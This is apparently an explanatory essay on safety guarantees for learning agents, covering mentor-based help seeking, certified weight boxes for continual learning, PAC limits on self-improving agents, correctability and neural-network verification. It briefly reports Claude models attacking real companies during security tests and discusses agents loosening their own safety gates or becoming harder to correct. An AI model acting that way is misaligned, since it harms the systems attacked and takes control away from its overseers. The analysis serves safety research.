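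A mentor may also face a situation that is new to them. Suppose somebody has covered an open shaft with a dust sheet. The robot has never seen a dust sheet on the floor, so it correctly asks for help. The mentor has never seen one there either, assumes it is harmless and sends the robot across. The robot falls in, but its regret for that step is zero, because the mentor would have done the same. The theorem still holds, but only because it measures the robot's safety against the mentor's. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better to avoid the application.

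Asking the mentor what to do, rather than whether the agent's own plan is safe, helps because, as Cohen and Hutter note, people may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves. But an agent that has made different choices from the mentor's may reach situations the mentor would never have got into, which the mentor's good record doesn't cover.

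The other difficult case is a state that looks familiar but isn't. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The two would normally carry a similar risk of cancer, but suppose the risk rises sharply above 3 mm. An agent that measures similarity by width will treat the larger spot like the smaller one and won't ask for help. If following the old advice becomes 50 percentage points more dangerous over that tenth of a millimetre, L has to be at least 5 per millimetre. If the whole increase happens within a thousandth of a millimetre, L has to be at least 500 per millimetre, which makes the bound a hundred times weaker. If the risk jumps at a single point, no finite L is large enough.

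Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself. But someone still has to supply those distances, and Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they call a major open problem. The Claude models that attacked real companies during cybersecurity tests similarly mistook real systems for part of an exercise. The robot with the dust sheet asked for help, so a better mentor could have saved it. But an agent that wrongly finds a situation familiar doesn't ask, so the quality of the mentor makes no difference.

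## Policies that keep changing after they are certified

Suppose a verifier certifies a robot's policy and the robot then keeps learning. The policy is usually computed by a neural network, whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which action the robot takes in each situation. The proof covers only one setting of those weights, so the certificate no longer applies once the next update changes them, even if the new policy is safer than the old one.

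A shield still works after the policy is updated, but engineers need a model of the environment to build one, and it has to run for as long as the robot does. The alternative is to find out how far the policy can change before its proof fails, and to keep further learning within that limit.

### Learning that never stops

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Precup and colleagues call a problem continual if all of the best available agents for it are continual learning agents, meaning that they never stop learning. The definition relies on a set of base policies, such as all the policies that one neural network can compute with different weights. A learning rule picks a base policy after each new experience, and an agent stops learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single base policy forever. An agent that used an optimal base policy from the start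 would never need to switch, so a continual problem has no optimal base policy.

Their example is an agent in a grid with ten possible layouts of walls and rewards. At each step, the layout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another, and the agent can't see which one is current. Averaged over 250 runs, a learner that kept updating at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose updates shrank to zero.

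Whether an agent counts as learning under this definition depends on the choice of base policies. Any agent, however much it learns, is also a single fixed function from its whole history to its next action. If the base policies include that function, the agent doesn't count as learning. Abel and colleagues accept this, but reply that memory and computing power limit the choice in practice. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has no consensus definition. The choice of base policies also determines what a safety proof has to cover. Once the agent switches to a different base policy, a theorem about the old one no longer applies, but a theorem about the whole function still does.

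Many deployed systems learn in steps instead. Engineers freeze a policy, release it, and train a replacement when performance drops. Each policy stays fixed until the next one replaces it, so there is time to verify it.

An agent can also adapt within an episode without changing its weights. The network takes a record of recent actions and observations as input, so the robot can adjust to a slippery floor after its first few moves. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers agents that solve new tasks this way, sometimes using records that span several episodes. A certificate for such an agent doesn't lapse as the agent adapts, but it has to hold for every record the network might receive.

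### The case for never freezing an agent

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that a deployed agent should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal and can't find or represent an optimal policy. They oppose the practice they call "train-then-fix" because they think a frozen policy gets worse as the agent's own actions change the world, outside conditions change, people revise their goals, and the agent meets situations that its training didn't include. They exempt problems that an agent can solve completely, such as checkers.

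In their experiment, an agent has to swing a pendulum upright while rust builds up in the joint. The agent learned throughout a 250,000-step run, and the experimenters froze a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps. The later copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but on the rusting one the copies got worse as friction grew, while the learner stayed close to its best. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

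They also cite two commercial systems that learn while in use. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and trains on users' responses in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. With this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learns from completed matches and brings in over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

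Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which has risks of its own. They are answering the objection that fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them thoroughly before release. Their answer shows that an old certificate can stop being useful, but not that a learner is safer. The pendulum experiment measures reward, and the commercial figures measure acceptance and revenue, so neither measures safety directly. A bad code suggestion also does much less harm than a fall into a hole. They recommend monitoring the learner continually and keeping fallback policies ready, but these fallbacks are themselves fixed policies that somebody has to have checked.

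A system that keeps learning never has a final policy to test. Elelimy and colleagues treat all past experience as training and all future experience as testing. If a system were updated as often as Cursor's, engineers would have 12 to 16 policies a day to certify. They could gather evidence quickly, because Cursor receives 3,000 requests in under a second. But a robot that makes a hundred trips a day and learns every night yields only a hundred trials of each policy.

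### Rechecking or planning ahead

One response is to verify every update before it takes effect. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) speeds this up by reusing parts of the proof for the previous network. Its geometric mean speed-up over verifying from scratch was 2.4 times, and its largest was 43 times. At the mean speed-up, a five-hour check would take about two hours, which would barely keep up with Cursor's update cycle and is too slow for a robot that updates after every step. The check may also fail, and then the robot has to go back to its old policy.

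The other response is to prove a property of many policies in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) gives each weight an interval and verifies the network for all values in the intervals, so the result holds after any update that keeps the weights inside them. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) uses such intervals to limit how much a network forgets. The method starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the network is accurate enough on the task it has just learned.

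*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a general method. It defines an update procedure as safe if the updated model's expected error on the original task stays below a limit, whatever new data the procedure receives, including data chosen by an attacker. But the definition ignores performance on the new task, so a procedure that never changes the model counts as safe.

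Some methods allow some learning by finding a certified region, a set of weight settings for which every resulting model meets the specification. The simplest shape is a box, in which each weight has its own lower and upper limit. After an update, the program moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one. This works with any training algorithm, because the proof depends only on the resulting weights.

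### How to check a whole box at once

A box contains infinitely many policies, so a verifier cannot test them one by one. Interval bound propagation instead computes lower and upper bounds on the outputs of each layer of the network in turn.

For example, a robot in a cell might have a safe action and an unsafe one. A tiny network multiplies an input of 1 by a weight of 2 to get an inner value of 2. It then multiplies that value by 1 to score the safe action and by 0.5 to score the unsafe one. The scores are 2 and 1, so the robot takes the safe action.

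Now let each of the three weights vary by up to 0.1. The inner value lies between 1.9 and 2.1. The safe score is therefore at least 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, and the unsafe score is at most 0.6 × 2.1 = 1.26. The lowest safe score is above the highest unsafe score, so every policy in the box takes the safe action.

Suppose a learning update would then change the weight for the safe action from 1 to 0.7 and the weight for the unsafe action from 0.5 to 0.9. The unsafe action would outscore the safe one by 1.8 to 1.4. Clipping limits the two weights to 0.9 and 0.6, so the safe action scores higher, by 1.8 to 1.2.

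The calculation never certifies an unsafe box, but it can fail to certify a safe one. If each weight can vary by up to 0.2, the calculation gives a lowest score of 1.44 for the safe action and a highest score of 1.54 for the unsafe one, so it can't certify the box. But every policy in the box is safe, because both scores always use the same inner value, and the safe action's weight is at least 0.8 while the unsafe action's is at most 0.7. The calculation instead uses the lowest inner value for the safe action's score and the highest for the unsafe action's. As a result, it can certify changes of only up to about 0.18 per weight, whereas the true limit is 0.25.

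Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider. Changes to the early layers loosen the bounds most, so in a deep network those layers may end up almost frozen. In tests on photographs and text, they avoided much of this difficulty by updating only the last layer of an already trained network.

Safety here is an average over a whole distribution of inputs, but it can be measured only on a finite set of examples. A standard correction, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a margin of √(ln(1/β) / 2N) for N examples and a failure probability of β. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so an error limit of 10% requires a measured bound of 6.1% or less. The examples must be i.i.d. samples from that distribution and must not have been used to choose the box.

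### Labelling unsafe actions

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified boxes to reinforcement learning and avoids the sampling problem by checking every relevant state. Its method can't handle the slippery floor, because it labels an action unsafe if there is any chance that the next state is a hole. The method requires at least one safe action in every cell where some action is unsafe, and the cells directly above the holes have none.

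On a dry version of the same floor, it works in three steps:

1. **Label the unsafe actions.** Moving south is unsafe in the three cells above the holes, and moving sideways into a hole is unsafe in the two bottom corners. Each of these five cells also has three safe actions. The other cells need no check.
2. **Compute the box.** Starting from a policy that is safe in all five cells, an optimiser widens the intervals around its weights as far as it can while interval bound propagation still certifies every policy inside.
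3. **Clip each update.** The robot learns its new task with an ordinary algorithm, and after every step the program moves any stray weights back into the box.

One-step labels are enough here because a safe action always leads to a cell from which the robot can again choose a safe action.

The second step needs a test for whether a policy is safe in a given cell. SafeAdapt assumes greedy action choice, meaning that the deployed robot always takes its policy's most probable action. That action is either safe or unsafe, so a test based on it alone gives an optimiser no gradient to follow. SafeAdapt therefore requires the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly, to exceed a threshold.

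If M actions are safe and their total probability is above the threshold M/(1 + M), the most probable action must be safe. The safe actions' average probability is above 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). The unsafe actions share the remaining probability, which is less than 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the most probable.

With three safe actions, the threshold for their total probability is 3/4. A policy that gives them 26%, 25% and 25% passes with a total of 76%, which leaves 24% for the unsafe action. A policy that gives them 25%, 25% and 24% fails, and the unsafe action is its most probable at 26%. A policy that gives them 50%, 5% and 5% also fails, even though its most probable action is safe. The test thus excludes some safe policies, which makes the box smaller than it could be. If the number of safe actions differs between cells, SafeAdapt uses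 the threshold for the largest number in every cell.

### How much safety the other methods forgot

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, it collects safe apples and has to avoid poisoned ones. The holes and apples are in different places in the new task than in the original. They compared SafeAdapt with unconstrained training and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them.

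The table gives averages over ten random seeds. "Safe choices" is the share of states where the policy chooses a safe action, counting only states with at least one unsafe action. "Safe runs" is the share of runs without an unsafe step. Both are measured on the original task, after the agent has adapted to the new one.

| Environment | Method | Safe choices | Safe runs | Reward, original task | Reward, new task |
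|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | No adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake | Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | No adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unconstrained | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
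| Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The Frozen Lake results show catastrophic forgetting of safety. The unconstrained agents still chose safely in 88% of the critical states, but nine out of ten fell into a hole when they returned to the original lake, because one unsafe choice on the route is enough to cause a fall. EWC helped, but four of its ten agents still fell.

In Poisoned Apple, the other methods also made unsafe choices in some states, but their routes never passed through those states, so every run was safe. A tester who looked only at the runs would have found no difference between the three methods, though a different starting position might have revealed one. SafeAdapt's guarantee holds for every starting position in the original task.

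SafeAdapt's perfect safety scores follow from the theorem, so they are less informative than how much the agents could still learn. On the two small grids, the agents did as well at the new task as the unconstrained agents. But in Poisoned Apple, their reward on the original task fell by more than half, because the guarantee covers safety but not performance.

Anisimov and colleagues also tried a second set of Frozen Lake layouts, with grids of 4×4, 6×6 and 8×8. The unconstrained agents never completed a safe run on the original task. EWC's safe-run rates were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, and SafeAdapt's was 1.00 on every grid. On the new task, SafeAdapt's success rate was 1.00 on the two smaller grids and 0.88 on the largest, where the other two methods always succeeded. (The rates of 0.12 and 0.88 match one and seven runs out of eight, although the paper reports ten seeds.) Even the largest grid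 has only 64 cells, so we can learn little from these tests about how useful the boxes would be in a bigger world.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem states that every policy in the box, and therefore every policy the agent has while it adapts, chooses only safe actions in the original task. It requires finitely many states and actions, correct labels, a safe action in every critical state, a starting policy that passes the threshold, and greedy action selection.

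SafeAdapt doesn't require the probability of each transition, but whoever writes the labels must know every way a single action can lead to harm. For example, the labels for a floor with a cat on it are wrong if they ignore the cat.

Greedy choice also excludes exploration. PPO, the learning algorithm in these experiments, explores by choosing actions at random according to their probabilities. A policy can pass the threshold of 3/4 and still give the unsafe action a probability of nearly 25%. A robot that explored the original floor with such a policy would have about a 6% chance of surviving ten visits to critical cells. The certificate therefore covers a robot that learns elsewhere, for example in a simulator, and then acts greedily on the original floor, but not one that learns by experiment on that floor.

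### A new hole

Suppose the certified policy takes the robot straight east along the middle row of the dry floor, and a hole opens in the centre of that row.

```
.  .  .  .  .
R  .  O  .  C
.  O  O  O  .
```

The robot's second move takes it into the new hole. The certificate is still valid because the label for that move describes the original floor, where moving east from there was safe. If the robot trains on the new floor, it may fall many times before it learns to go around the hole along the top row, and every policy it uses during that training satisfies the theorem.

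Coursey and colleagues define safe continual reinforcement learning more strictly, requiring the policy to meet the safety limits of the current task and all earlier tasks. SafeAdapt guarantees only that it meets the earlier task's limits. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* describes the same gap more generally, in which a policy can satisfy an outdated constraint without being safe. The guarantees for its adaptive constraints depend on detecting and predicting the change accurately enough.

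### When the box holds no good policy

Anisimov and colleagues state that the certified box may contain no policy that reaches the goal of the new task. This can happen when the two tasks conflict. Suppose builders fill in the three original holes and dig two new ones, in the top and middle cells of the third column. The robot can now reach the charger only along the bottom row, and to get there it has to step into a cell that used to be a hole. No certified policy takes that step, however large the box is.

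A policy can avoid this conflict if its input identifies the current task. In the Frozen Lake experiments, the network's input includes a task marker, so the agent can avoid a cell in one task and enter it in the other. But someone has to set the marker correctly. If a robot receives the new task's marker while it is on the old floor, no certificate covers what it does there.

A policy that is safe in the original task and successful in the new one may still lie outside the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the largest boxes weren't the most useful, because the optimiser gave wide ranges to weights that hardly mattered and very narrow ranges to the decisive ones. They trained a network on one pair of handwritten digits, computed a box, and then trained it on a second pair. Accuracy on the second pair averaged only 20%, but rose to 73% when they used a sample of the future data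 to decide which weights needed room to change. Without such a sample, the best average was 39%. Engineers can therefore build a much better box if they know what the agent will have to learn next, but in an open environment they often don't.

To keep earlier guarantees, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute a box for every task and restrict the weights to the region where all the boxes overlap. This region always contains the current policy, but it can never grow. If each new task shrinks every weight's interval by a fifth, the intervals are 11% of their original width after ten tasks. A continual learner that keeps all its old certificates may therefore gradually lose the ability to learn. Adding new units to its network doesn't easily solve this, because the old proofs don't cover weights added after verification.

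## Scale: larger models, larger worlds and longer runs

If an agent's certificates restrict its learning too much, it could grow, for example by adding units to its network or storing more of its experience. But most bounds contain quantities that increase with the size of the agent or its world. A learner that can represent more patterns needs more data before its test results are informative. An agent in a world with more states takes longer to learn which ones are dangerous, and a verifier takes longer to check a larger network. Any of these can make a guarantee vacuous even when all its assumptions hold.

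### How much data a learner needs

Suppose a robot has to learn which stretches of a corridor are slippery. Its only input is its position, a number between −1 and 1, and it learns from 10,000 positions labelled "slippery" or "dry". A predictor is a rule that labels every position, and the robot's hypothesis class is the set of predictors it can choose from.

The usual standard for success is PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if some algorithm meets this condition:

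**For every ε and δ above zero, there is a number of examples m that is enough, whatever distribution the examples come from, for the algorithm to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class.**

The result is "probably" (δ) "approximately" (ε) correct. Dann and colleagues compare regret with a PAC criterion that applies the same idea to episodes of reinforcement learning.

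Whether a class is learnable depends on how many different predictors it contains. For a single predictor chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the error rate measured on m examples is usually within about 1/√m of the true rate. But the robot chooses its predictor after seeing the examples, and in a large class some predictors fit them by luck. For the bound to hold for all N predictors at once, the margin has to grow to about √(ln N / m).

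Predictors that agree on every example count as one here, even when the class is infinite. The VC dimension, the measure of learnability from the asking-for-help theorems, limits how many distinct predictors remain. It is the size of the largest set of positions that the class can label in every possible combination. Threshold predictors, such as "slippery to the right of this point", have a VC dimension of 1, and on ten positions they produce only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

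A class with VC dimension K produces at most about (2.718 × m/K)^K combinations on m examples. The logarithm of this bound is K times a factor that grows slowly with m, so the margin is about √(K/m) if we ignore that factor and constants.

### An agent that enlarges its own model

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study what happens to this bound when an agent can change its own hypothesis class. In their example, the agent fits a polynomial and labels a position by whether the polynomial is positive there. A polynomial of degree d crosses zero at most d times, and the class has VC dimension d + 1. The agent may raise the degree by one whenever it can prove that this increases its utility, an internal score based on its evidence so far.

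For 10,000 examples, the margin grows as follows:

| Degree | VC dimension K | √(K/10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 1.0 |

At degree 10, the robot's true error rate is within about 3 percentage points of the measured one. At degree 1,000, a measured error of 5% is compatible with a true error of 37%. At degree 10,000, some polynomial fits all 10,000 labels even if they are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the true error is low. Each step raises K by only 1, so no single step looks dangerous.

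Wang and colleagues define the reachable envelope as the set of all predictors the agent could reach through edits it would accept. Their main theorem is that this set is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

If the VC dimension is finite, the standard bound applies to the whole envelope at once, so it covers whichever predictor the agent ends up with. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any number of examples m, the envelope shatters some set of 2m positions. Suppose all of these positions are equally likely and a coin toss decides each label. The agent sees at most m of them and can only guess the other labels, so it gets half of those wrong on average. Its expected error is therefore at least 25%, although some predictor in the envelope gets every label right. Since this holds for every m, no number of examples can guarantee an expected error below 25%.

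The theorem has to use the envelope because the capacity of the agent's current class can be misleading. A class with only one predictor has a VC dimension of 0. If an agent keeps replacing its one predictor and can choose any replacement, its current class always has a VC dimension of 0, but its envelope contains every possible predictor.

Edits to the agent's representation or architecture can enlarge the envelope. A new optimiser only changes how the agent searches the class it already has, and new hardware matters only if it changes what the agent can compute. Shrinking an agent can also do harm. An agent with a fixed number of memory states can't learn where a single threshold lies if it could be at any whole number, because the agent can remember only a limited number of different thresholds.

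Long training can be a problem even when the class stays the same. Wang and colleagues add up the sizes of all the learning steps to get a total M, and bound the expected gap between true and training error by

(2LG/m) × M × e^(βM),

where L, G and β measure how sharply the loss responds to changes in the weights. If all three are 1 and there are 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.05% for M = 1, about 15% for M = 5 and more than 100% for M = 7. The result also requires a schedule of learning steps that doesn't depend on the training data.

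### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps a self-modifying agent within the bound. The agent accepts an edit only if it passes two gates:

- **Capacity.** The new class lies inside a fixed set of predictors with a VC dimension of at most K. The engineers choose this set before they look at the validation data, a separate sample for checking edits.
- **Validation.** On the validation data, the new predictor's error is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the margin that covers every predictor in the fixed set, and τ is the improvement that the engineers demand.

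The validation gate needs a margin of 2ε because the old predictor may look worse than it is by up to ε, and the new one may look better than it is by the same amount. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ. The agent can reuse the same validation data for any number of edits because the margin covers every predictor it might propose. The minimum improvement of τ also limits the number of accepted edits. If the agent starts with an error of 30%, the best available predictor has an error of 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 edits.

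With 10,000 validation examples and τ of one point, an edit has to lower the measured error by about 7.6 points if K = 11 and by about 64 points if K = 1,001. A predictor that is already better than guessing cannot improve by 64 points, so at K = 1,001 the gate preserves the guarantee by rejecting every edit.

The theorems assume i.i.d. data, but a robot that decides where to walk also decides which examples it sees. Wang and colleagues say that such data would need different proof techniques. They analyse one kind of edit at a time, and limiting each kind separately doesn't necessarily limit their combination. Engineers need a computable upper bound on capacity that stays valid when they combine components, but the paper leaves finding one as an open problem.

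The agent must not be able to weaken the gate either. An agent that accepts any edit that raises its utility has a reason to loosen a gate that blocks some of those edits. If the agent may edit the gate, those edits need a check, which itself needs a check, and so on. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate immutable, enforcing it from outside the agent, or requiring every change to it to preserve the same capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved the regress.

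Even when all this holds, the guarantee limits the error rate but not the harm that errors cause. A predictor with a 3% error rate might make all its mistakes on the most slippery stretch of the corridor.

### Large networks generalise anyway

Modern neural networks can work well even when their capacity is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, has 138 million weights and learned from about 1.3 million photographs. If its capacity K is roughly the number of weights and m is the number of photographs, √(K/m) is about 10. The bound then allows an error rate of 1,000%, which rules nothing out, yet VGG-16 recognises new photographs well. The bound is this loose because a PAC guarantee has to hold for every distribution, including one with random labels, and real photographs are far more orderly.

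Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that although a fixed large model may happen to generalise well, a learner that keeps enlarging itself has no general guarantee that it will. They are right that the guarantee disappears, but this doesn't show that the agent gets worse. For an agent built on a network like VGG-16, this guarantee was already vacuous before the first edit.

For real agents, the ratio of capacity to data matters more than whether capacity is finite. A computer with n bits of storage can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs, and a class of 2ⁿ predictors has a VC dimension of at most n. An agent confined to a one-terabyte disk therefore has finite capacity, though it may be as high as 8 trillion. The theorem implies that such an agent's envelope is learnable, but the bound may not exclude anything until there are more than 8 trillion examples.

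Some guarantees remain even when the VC dimension is infinite. Structural risk minimisation, an older method, penalises complicated predictors and can learn a predictor from the set of polynomials of all degrees, which has an infinite VC dimension. The number of examples the method needs depends on how complicated the right predictor is, so nobody can state it in advance.

The paper also proves that some agents will destroy their own ability to learn. This result assumes that the agent can always make an edit that raises its capacity without worsening its fit, and that its utility includes an explicit bonus for capacity, so it always gains by growing. Without the bonus, the robot in the corridor has no reason to go beyond degree 9,999, since a polynomial of that degree already fits all its examples.

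But by then its measured error is useless as evidence. Rewarding a good fit is enough to raise capacity until it matches the data, and the bonus is needed only to push capacity to infinity. If noisy examples keep arriving, the degree can keep rising too. Assuming a bonus therefore weakens the theorem more than it weakens the practical warning.

### Safety as the ability to be corrected

In a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argue more broadly that tests of behaviour certify only an agent's current policy, while the safety of a self-modifying agent also depends on whether people can still correct it later. They call an agent teachable if, after any edits it is allowed to make to itself, new information from people can still change its beliefs and decisions in a way that generalises.

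Capacity matters because corrections are scarce. Suppose people give an agent 100 corrections about dangerous floors. An agent with a small hypothesis class has to change its general idea of a dangerous floor to fit them. An agent with a very large one can store each correction as an exception and leave everything else unchanged, and it would still pass any test that repeats the 100 cases.

Their experiment compared two learners on an artificial classification task. One stopped when its learning steps added up to 2.40, and the other continued to 5.76. The two learners had almost identical accuracy, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. Both then received the same small set of corrections. On new examples of the same kind, accuracy rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first learner and by 0.44 for the second.

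This is weak evidence. The difference of 0.06 points is much smaller than the reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33, although Wang and colleagues stress that the decline was consistent as training continued. The experiment also keeps the hypothesis class fixed, so it tests longer training and not growing capacity. They present it as a toy illustration.

In response to the objection that hard limits on behaviour are safer than teachability, they agree that such limits are often the best immediate protection, but argue that an agent can obey them while becoming harder to correct. To detect this, they propose giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections at intervals and measuring how much its behaviour changes. They also suggest reserving part of the network for corrections, so that ordinary training can't use it up. This would reduce performance somewhat, a trade-off they compare to keeping a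 safe braking distance.

Teachability also conflicts with some of the guarantees for changing policies. A certified box, such as SafeAdapt's, restricts a supervisor's corrections as much as an attacker's data. If the right correction lies outside the box, the agent can't accept it without losing its certificate. But an agent that accepts every correction also accepts malicious ones.

### Larger worlds

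If twenty boxes, each either open or shut, were added beside the slippery floor of fifteen cells, the number of states would rise to 15 × 2²⁰, or about 15.7 million. The shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require samples of every action in every state, so the robot would need about 63 million samples to try each combination once. In the regret bound of Cheung and colleagues, the factor that depends on the number of states would be about 10,000 times larger.

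An agent can avoid learning about each state separately if similar states carry similar risks. The asking-for-help agent of Plaut and colleagues relies on this, but when n numbers describe each state, its regret after T steps is of order

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

so its average regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors gives these values:

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until it is 0.01 |
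|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10¹² |
| 3 | 0.18 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |

At a billion steps a second, 10⁴⁴ steps would take about 3 × 10²⁷ years.

The exponent comes from the number of questions needed to cover the space. The agent needs about 1/ε answers to have advice within a distance ε of every point on a line of length 1, about 1/ε² in a square with sides of that length, and about 1/εⁿ in n dimensions. As n grows, it therefore has to accept a larger ε and treat less similar states as familiar. For n = 10 and a million steps, the theorem sets ε at about 0.28 of the side length. The number of questions grows at the same rate as the regret, so the agent asks for help on about 53% of its steps.

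Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They point out that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for environments where every mistake is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent, so traps are probably not the cause. They suggest giving the agent an initial set of data so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

A shorter description of each state would also help. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, but a robot may need only a few facts from it, such as the distance to the nearest hole. Engineers could then use the row for n = 1 or 2 instead of an infeasible one, but they would have to show that the short description leaves out nothing dangerous, which brings back the closed-environment assumption.

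### Why verification gets harder

A verifier has to cover every input in a given range. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers can rule out many combinations without checking each one, but no known method is always fast. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the verification problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also lead to fast solutions for a large family of other difficult problems.

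One of these is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the values violate this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. The network has one such unit for each clause and outputs 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 only if every clause is true. A second output can flag any input that is neither 0 nor 1. Proving that the first output never reaches 1 without such a flag is the same as proving that the formula has no solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest verification competition, which includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas because the correct answers are known in advance.

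Interval bound propagation, the method behind the certified boxes, is fast because it doesn't check which combinations of values can occur together. But this makes its bounds looser as networks get deeper, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found. In a two-layer example without ReLUs, the inputs x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes a = (x + y)/2 and b = (x − y)/2, which also lie between −1 and 1. The second layer computes a + b and a − b, which equal x and y. Because the method ignores how a and b are related, it bounds each output between −2 and 2, twice the true range.

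The interval calculation adds the largest values of a and b as if the two were independent. This gives an upper bound of 2 for a + b, although a can equal 1 only when b is 0. The interval is now twice as wide as it should be, and every further pair of layers doubles that factor, so after 20 layers the interval is 1,024 times too wide. The factor is different in real networks, but the cause is the same.

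Better methods track some of these connections. If the bounds are still too loose, these methods split the problem into one case where a particular unit is on and another where it is off. Each split tightens the bounds but can double the number of cases. Verifiers for large networks therefore tend to be sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify a false claim but sometimes return no answer.

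### What verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN, the best tool in the competition's main track, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the claim in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a set of 300-unit networks used to work out how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision, in less than two minutes each. The 10⁹⁰ combinations are a worst case, and checking these networks takes far fewer.

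Other networks are harder to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe tests of six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easier to verify. The task was to prove that tiny changes to a picture never change its label. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6% of pictures for one network and 14.3% for a wider version of it. The wider network was more accurate on ordinary pictures (85.4% against 83.5%), but the tool could certify its answers on fewer of them (60.3% against 66.0%). The extra timeouts alone could account for that drop.

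The number of inputs that can vary matters as well as the size of the model. The best tools solved 20 of 21 problems about image generators with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, in which only five input numbers vary. On classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, where all 3,072 numbers in the picture can change, the best tool solved 160 of 200.

Verifiers also contain bugs. One of the stronger tools returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN returned one. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI can evidently speed up writing verifiers, but the verification problem remains NP-hard.

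The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. In the benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, the networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters in two or three layers. The benchmark's designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. AI companies rarely publish the size of their strongest models, but Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

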